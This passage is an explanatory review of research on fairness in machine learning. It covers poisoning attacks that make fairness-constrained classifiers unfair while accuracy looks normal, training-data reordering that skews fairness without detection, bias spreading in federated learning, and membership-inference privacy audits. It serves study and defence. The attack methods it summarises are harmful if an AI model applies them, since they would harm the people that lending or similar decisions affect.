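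The proof uses two possible populations that differ only in two rare kinds of people, and two classifiers, each better for one of the populations. The attacker adds records of these rare kinds of people with their groups and labels swapped, in the exact proportion that makes both populations produce the same training data. More data cannot help, because nothing in the data indicates which population it came from.

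In another pair of theorems, the attacker increases unfairness while leaving accuracy at its best possible value, so a bank that monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack. For demographic parity, the increase in unfairness is at least α/(2P₀), or 0.10 in the same example.

These bounds assume that the algorithm must choose from a fixed set of deterministic classifiers. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, drop that assumption. Their model can ignore its classifier with some probability, which depends on the person's group, and give a random or fixed answer instead. They require exact fairness on the corrupted data and ask how much accuracy it costs. (They describe the earlier result as a constant loss of accuracy, but Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems put the loss of accuracy at order α and the larger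 damage in fairness.)

For demographic parity, the cost is only of order α, the same as without any fairness constraint. Corruption can shift the approval rate of a group with population share r by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)r+\alpha}$$

If 1% of the data is corrupted and a group makes up 5% of the population, the shift is about 17 percentage points. Randomly overriding some of the model's decisions for that group can cancel the shift. Because the group is small, this changes fewer than 1% of all decisions, so the model loses little accuracy. But changing up to 17% of the group's decisions can make the model unfair to that group on clean data, even though it looks fair on the corrupted data.

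Equal opportunity causes a larger loss of accuracy, of order √α, and Blum and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better. The difficulty arises when a group's true positive rate is near 100%. If the attacker adds a few records that push it from 95% to 100%, the model can lower it by the right amount only by singling out those records. It may be easier to raise the other group's rate, which causes mistakes in that group. In the paper's worst case, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can force an error rate of at least 5% on a problem that a classifier could otherwise solve without error.

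Under equalized odds, the definition that Chang and colleagues used, the loss can be constant however small α is. Suppose the smaller group's share of the population is no more than α, and half the people in each group are qualified. The attacker copies every record in the small group and gives the copy the opposite label. No classifier, randomized or not, can now tell qualified from unqualified members of that group, so it approves both at the same rate p. Equalized odds then requires the rate p for qualified and unqualified people in the large group as well, and the error rate there is

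$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)+\tfrac{1}{2}p=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The model does no better than a coin flip for nearly everyone. Allowing a small gap barely helps, since by the same algebra, limiting the gap to 0.1 still leaves an error rate of at least 40%.

The suspicion was right for equalized odds, at least in the extreme case. Randomizing the classifier doesn't help in that case, and both fairness methods in the COMPAS experiment already return randomized classifiers. But the proof requires an entire group to be no larger than the attacker's share of the data. In the COMPAS experiment, the smaller group made up about 40% of the clean records, and the poisoned records outnumbered only one of its subgroups. For demographic parity, Blum and colleagues show that a fairness constraint need not make accuracy more fragile by more than a constant factor.

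Other notions of fairness may go together with robustness. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proves that when an attacker corrupts only the labels, learning with the lowest possible error is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a fairness notion that requires predictions to be right on average in each of many overlapping subpopulations. The attacks exploit the way equalized odds forces one group's error rate up to match another's, which multiaccuracy doesn't do.

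### Attacks on ordinary models and a possible defence

Models trained without fairness constraints are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) attack four ordinary types of classifier to make them unfair. Their method finds people whose predicted label differs from the one the attacker wants for their group, such as women predicted positive when the attacker wants women predicted negative. It then adds copies of their records to the training data with the label the attacker wants. With enough of these copies, the model learns to predict the label from the group alone. On COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute, the attack raised the equalized odds gap of logistic regression by 0.77.

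That result required as many poison records as clean ones, and accuracy fell by 28 points, which any developer would notice. The gap rose by only 0.16 when the attack targeted a nearest-neighbour classifier. Chan and Tong leave models trained for fairness to future work, so their results cannot show whether a constraint helps or hurts. But they do reveal a weakness in the earlier comparison. Chang and colleagues tested their unconstrained model only against attacks on its accuracy, so the small rise in its gap, from 0.21 to 0.26, may understate what an attacker targeting fairness could do.

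Work on defences includes a method for federated learning by Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*. Each party reports the fairness gap of its own model, measured by equal opportunity, and the server gives party k the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-F_k}{\sum_i(\eta-F_i)}$$

where F is the reported gap and η is a setting slightly above 1. With η at 1.01, a party with a gap of 0.85 gets 9% of the total weight alongside two parties with gaps of 0.22, instead of the third it would get under equal weighting. Nobody's weight falls to zero, so the groups that a biased party's data represent still count. An earlier rule compared each party's gap with the average, which an attacker could exploit by staying close to the average.

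On Taiwanese credit records, an attacker whose accuracy looked normal got 41% to 54% less weight under the method than under a control that ignored how much data each party held. The method gave no protection when the honest parties' models were already unfair, because the attacker's gap then didn't stand out. Trivedi and colleagues also say the most important missing experiment is a comparison with FairTrade, a method that had done far better than the earlier rule against a similar attack.

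The defence depends on all parties reporting their gaps honestly, including any that deliberately send a biased model. Even honest reports might not be enough, because a model's gap can be much smaller on poisoned data than on clean data. In the COMPAS experiment, the reductions approach held the gap to 0.01 on the poisoned training data, but the same model's gap on clean data was 0.37. A party that measured fairness on poisoned records could therefore truthfully report a small gap and receive nearly full weight.

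## How the training process itself creates and spreads bias

In federated learning, one party can unintentionally make everyone's model less fair. Institutions use federated learning when law or policy stops them from sharing their records. *FedIncome* (2026), for instance, deals with digital lenders that want to estimate borrowers' incomes under such limits.

### One round of averaging

In each round, every party trains the current shared model on its own records, often for a single pass. The server then averages the resulting weights, the numbers by which a model multiplies its inputs, counting each party in proportion to its number of records:

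$$\theta^{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\theta_k^{t+1}$$

Here θ_k is party k's version of the model after local training, n_k is the number of records party k holds, and N is the total across all parties. Each party then receives the averaged model, and the next round begins.

Suppose three parties of equal size train a shared income model that uses sex as an input, and its weight on sex is 0.2. Sex predicts income strongly in one party's data, so its local training raises the weight to 0.8. The other two lower it to 0.1. The average is 0.33, so all three start the next round with a model that depends more on sex than before.

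Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, argue that federated learning spreads bias between parties with real data. They compare each party training alone, one model trained on everyone's pooled data, and federated training. In each setting, they measure the fairness gap on each party's own test records and average the gaps across parties. They measure a party's bias by the fairness gap of the model it trains alone.

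Their main experiments use US census data split among 51 simulated parties, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. Each party has 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. Small neural networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance or has a job. In a further experiment, image networks predict whether people in CelebA photographs are young, and the photographs are divided among the parties at random. The table gives the average equalized odds gap over five runs.

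| Task (protected attribute) | Alone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (race) | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Income (sex) | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Health coverage (race) | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Health coverage (sex) | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment (race) | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment (sex) | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| CelebA age (sex) | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

The abstract's general claim that parties experience more bias in federated learning than they would with pooled data holds in only three of the table's seven rows. In the four rows for health coverage and employment, federated training reduced the gap compared with training alone, and in three of those the gap ended slightly below the pooled model's.

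The states' data are more alike for health and employment than for income, which may be why averaging did no harm in those two cases. *Questionable Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) also links unfair federated models to differences between the parties' data. But the gap also grew on CelebA, where the photographs were assigned to parties at random. Any difference in bias between those parties was due to chance, so a few especially biased parties are unlikely to explain the increase.

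### How much of the increase comes from averaging

For income by sex, the gap is 0.052 larger under federated training than when parties train alone. Pooling the data without averaging models increases the gap by 0.031, so more than half of the federated increase seems to come from learning on more data. The federated and pooled models are also more accurate, at about 79% compared with 74% for parties training alone, and a weak model can have a small gap because it predicts the same outcome for nearly everyone. The remaining 0.021 is smaller than the standard deviation of the pooled model's gap across runs (0.030), although the difference between federated and pooled training is clearer under demographic parity, where the gap is 0.217 with federated training and 0.203 with pooled data.

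Chang and Shokri also tried five other federated algorithms on the income task. Four produced gaps by sex of about 0.20. The fifth, Scaffold, had a gap of only 0.099, but its accuracy was 69.5%, worse than training alone.

Most parties got a less fair income model by joining federated training, while the most biased parties got a fairer one. Chang and Shokri report a strong correlation between a party's bias and how much fairness it gained. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gain is the party's fairness gap when training alone minus its gap under the federated model, so both correlated quantities include the gap from training alone. If the two gaps were unrelated and varied equally across parties, the correlation would still be about 0.71.

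Their measure of influence avoids that problem. In each round they recompute the average without party i's update and see how the gap on party j's data changes:

$$I_{i,j}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i},D_j)-\Delta(\theta_t,D_j)\Big]$$

Here θ_t is the shared model in round t, θ_{t,−i} is the version without party i, and D_j is party j's data. A positive total means party i made the model fairer for party j. On the income task, more biased parties tended to make the model less fair for the others, while less biased parties tended to make it fairer, and both effects accumulated steadily over training. However, each term removes party i for only one round, so the other parties' updates still start from a model it helped to shape. Retraining without party i would be a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report one.

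### The weights that read sex

To find where the bias sits in the income model, Chang and Shokri looked at the first-layer weights that act directly on the sex input, which are 104 of the model's 1,792 weights. Relative to the rest of the layer, these weights grew when a biased party trained the model locally and shrank when the least biased party did.

They then rescaled the 104 weights in the finished model. Multiplying them by 0.1 cut the equalized odds gap from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 0.785 to 0.779. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96, almost the worst possible value, and accuracy fell to 0.67. Rescaling the other first-layer weights barely changed the gap.

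This shows that the model's gap depends on its sex input, but a model trained by one party alone would probably respond similarly. Comparing the three settings is more informative about averaging. Chang and Shokri estimated how much each input contributes to a prediction and found that dependence on sex fell over time in pooled training. In federated training, it hardly changed after the first 100 rounds and stayed well above the pooled level. They suggest that averaging keeps the model from finding less biased patterns.

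The main limitation is that sex was one of the model's inputs. Lenders, for example, may be forbidden to use it. A model without that input can still rely on features that correlate with the protected attribute, as postcodes do with race, and there is then no short list of weights to inspect or shrink. Chang and Shokri leave this case to future work. Their CelebA result shows that the gap can grow even when the network receives only pixels, but they did not trace how.

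### Repairs and exceptions

In one existing remedy, each party weights its records by subgroup before training. This worked well for sex, cutting the income gap from 0.198 to 0.045, with accuracy at 78.1%. It was less effective for race, where the gap fell from 0.514 to 0.367. Correcting for one attribute did almost nothing for the other, which matters because different parties may want to correct for different ones. The method also helped women partly by disadvantaging men.

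In an appendix, Chang and Shokri propose two other repairs without testing them. One is to train the early layers to discard information about the protected attribute. The other is personalization, where a party keeps part of its own model instead of overwriting it with the shared one. *Friends in Unexpected Places* (2024) later tested a related idea with five or six parties and found that grouping them by the fairness of their local models gave fairer results than averaging everyone together. One variant did less well on imbalanced data, apparently because bias had already spread during a shared phase before the grouping.

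Averaging can also remove bias. Bendoukha, Arcolezi and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, show that updates with opposite biases can cancel out. If one party's weight on sex is 0.5 and another's is −0.5, the average is zero. That arithmetic is exact only for simple models, though the team studied nonlinear ones too. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that, in large pretrained models, conflicting updates can instead interfere and leave the shared model more biased than any party's own. An auditor cannot use the fairness gap to predict which will happen, because the gap has no sign. A model that favours men can have the same gap as one that favours women.

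For the same reason, a shared model that is fair overall can be unfair everywhere it is used. *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that local biases can cancel out. If one of two equally large hospitals favours men by 20 points and the other favours women by 20, the overall difference can be zero. Local fairness does not guarantee a fair shared model either. In *Benefits of the Federation?*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) examine whether each party gains from joining, and conclude that a federation's goals have to fit its members' differing needs.

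All these measurements require someone to know each person's protected attribute. In federated learning the server doesn't see it, and parties cannot share outcomes broken down by group without giving up some privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) aims to solve this problem. *RESFL* (2025) offers a way to correct bias without protected-attribute labels. It groups people by how uncertain the model is about them, or by how the model represents them internally, and uses these groups to decide how much each party's update counts. The reported loss in fairness compared with using real labels was negligible, but measuring that loss required real labels, so a federation without them could not check it.

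### Chance and the order of the data

Even a single party training on fixed data can get a different fairness gap each time. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained a small neural network 50 times on the same Californian census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. They measured fairness by average odds, the mean of the gaps between men and women in true positive and false positive rates.

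This gap varied widely between runs, while the model's overall performance hardly changed. Ganesh and colleagues chart the spread but don't quantify it. The ranges for different bias-reduction methods overlap, so anyone who compares a single run of each could easily rank them wrongly.

Training runs differ by chance in their starting weights and in the order of the records during each pass through the data. When the researchers fixed the order and varied the starting weights, the gaps in different runs rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they fixed the starting weights and varied the order, the correlation was 0.04. The results were similar for employment and CelebA.

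Only the most recent training data seem to affect the fairness gap. The researchers trained 1,000 saved models with different training histories on the same sequence of batches, and within one pass the models' gaps had moved close together. Training for longer did not stabilize the gap, which was still fluctuating after 3,000 passes. The instability comes from the smallest subgroup, women earning more than $50,000. The share of them whose prediction changed at least once during the later passes was almost twice that of any other subgroup.

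That makes the gap easy to widen or narrow. Ganesh and colleagues ordered the data in one extra training pass so that the final batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women, and the model became about as fair as models trained with standard bias-reduction methods. When those batches instead contained one high-earning woman for every three low-earning women, the model became less fair than the ordinary model but lost little overall performance. This ordering also undermined two bias-reduction methods. Unlike poisoning, reordering does not add or alter records, so an inspector who checked the training data would find nothing wrong.

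An audit of one model is valid for that model, but it is poor evidence about the training method or about the model the same company trains next month from the same records. Repeating the training many times would give better evidence but takes a lot of computation. Ganesh and colleagues instead saved the model after each of the last passes through the data in a single run. The fairness gaps in these saved versions had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps in separate runs, so 50 saved versions can replace 50 runs with a fiftieth of the computation. They tested this only on small networks and not in federated training, where every party shuffles its own data.

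In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) look for sets of federated models that perform about equally well, so that each party can deploy the one that best suits its own data and fairness requirements.

### Privacy while the model is training

In federated learning, parties keep their records local, but the models they exchange still reveal something about those records. *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning* (Chang, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for each party to measure its own exposure that needs little computation. A model's confidence rises faster over the training rounds on records it trains on than on others. The party fits a straight line to the model's confidence on each record and labels the records with the steepest slopes as members of the training set. In the paper's test, this took about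 1.2 seconds per round, compared with 2.3 seconds for training.

On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack identified 54.4% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, compared with 15.2% of members for the best earlier attack. Parties with little data are the most exposed. When ten parties trained on CIFAR10, cutting each party's data from 10% to 1% of the full training set raised the share of members identified from 8.6% to 52.1%, at a false alarm rate of 2%. Risk also varied more between parties when their data differed.

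The audit does not break down results by protected group, so a party's average could hide a badly exposed subgroup, as it can in models trained under fairness constraints. A party could sort the same slopes by subgroup with almost no extra work, but small subgroups might have too few records. When Chang and colleagues used only 100 non-members to set the threshold, the attack did no better than guessing at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, while with 500 it identified 5.5% of members. *FinP* (2025) presents a training method that makes privacy risk more equal, and one measure of inequality fell from 0.28 to 0.12 on CIFAR10. CIFAR10 contains pictures of animals and vehicles, so the result is not evidence about protected groups.

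Differential privacy is the obvious defence, but evidence on how it affects fairness in federated learning is still thin. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) tests a method that limits unfairness both within each party and overall. Going from no privacy protection to a very strict setting (ε = 0.05) raised the gap within parties from 0.019 to 0.076 and the overall gap from 0.015 to 0.072. Both remained far below the 0.287 and 0.215 of plain federated averaging. Accuracy was 81% to 82% at every privacy setting, compared with 85% for plain averaging. Because the method corrects for bias throughout, these figures cannot show whether differential privacy alone would slow or speed up the spread of bias.

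Differential privacy might reduce bias or worsen it. *Can private machine learning be fair* cites evidence that it does most harm to parties whose data are far from the common pattern. Limiting unusual updates could restrain a biased party, but it would also restrain an honest one that serves an unusual population. *FedPF* (2025) instead applies differential privacy to the protected attribute itself. That protects the information people may most want to hide, but it also blurs the information a party needs to measure and correct its own bias.
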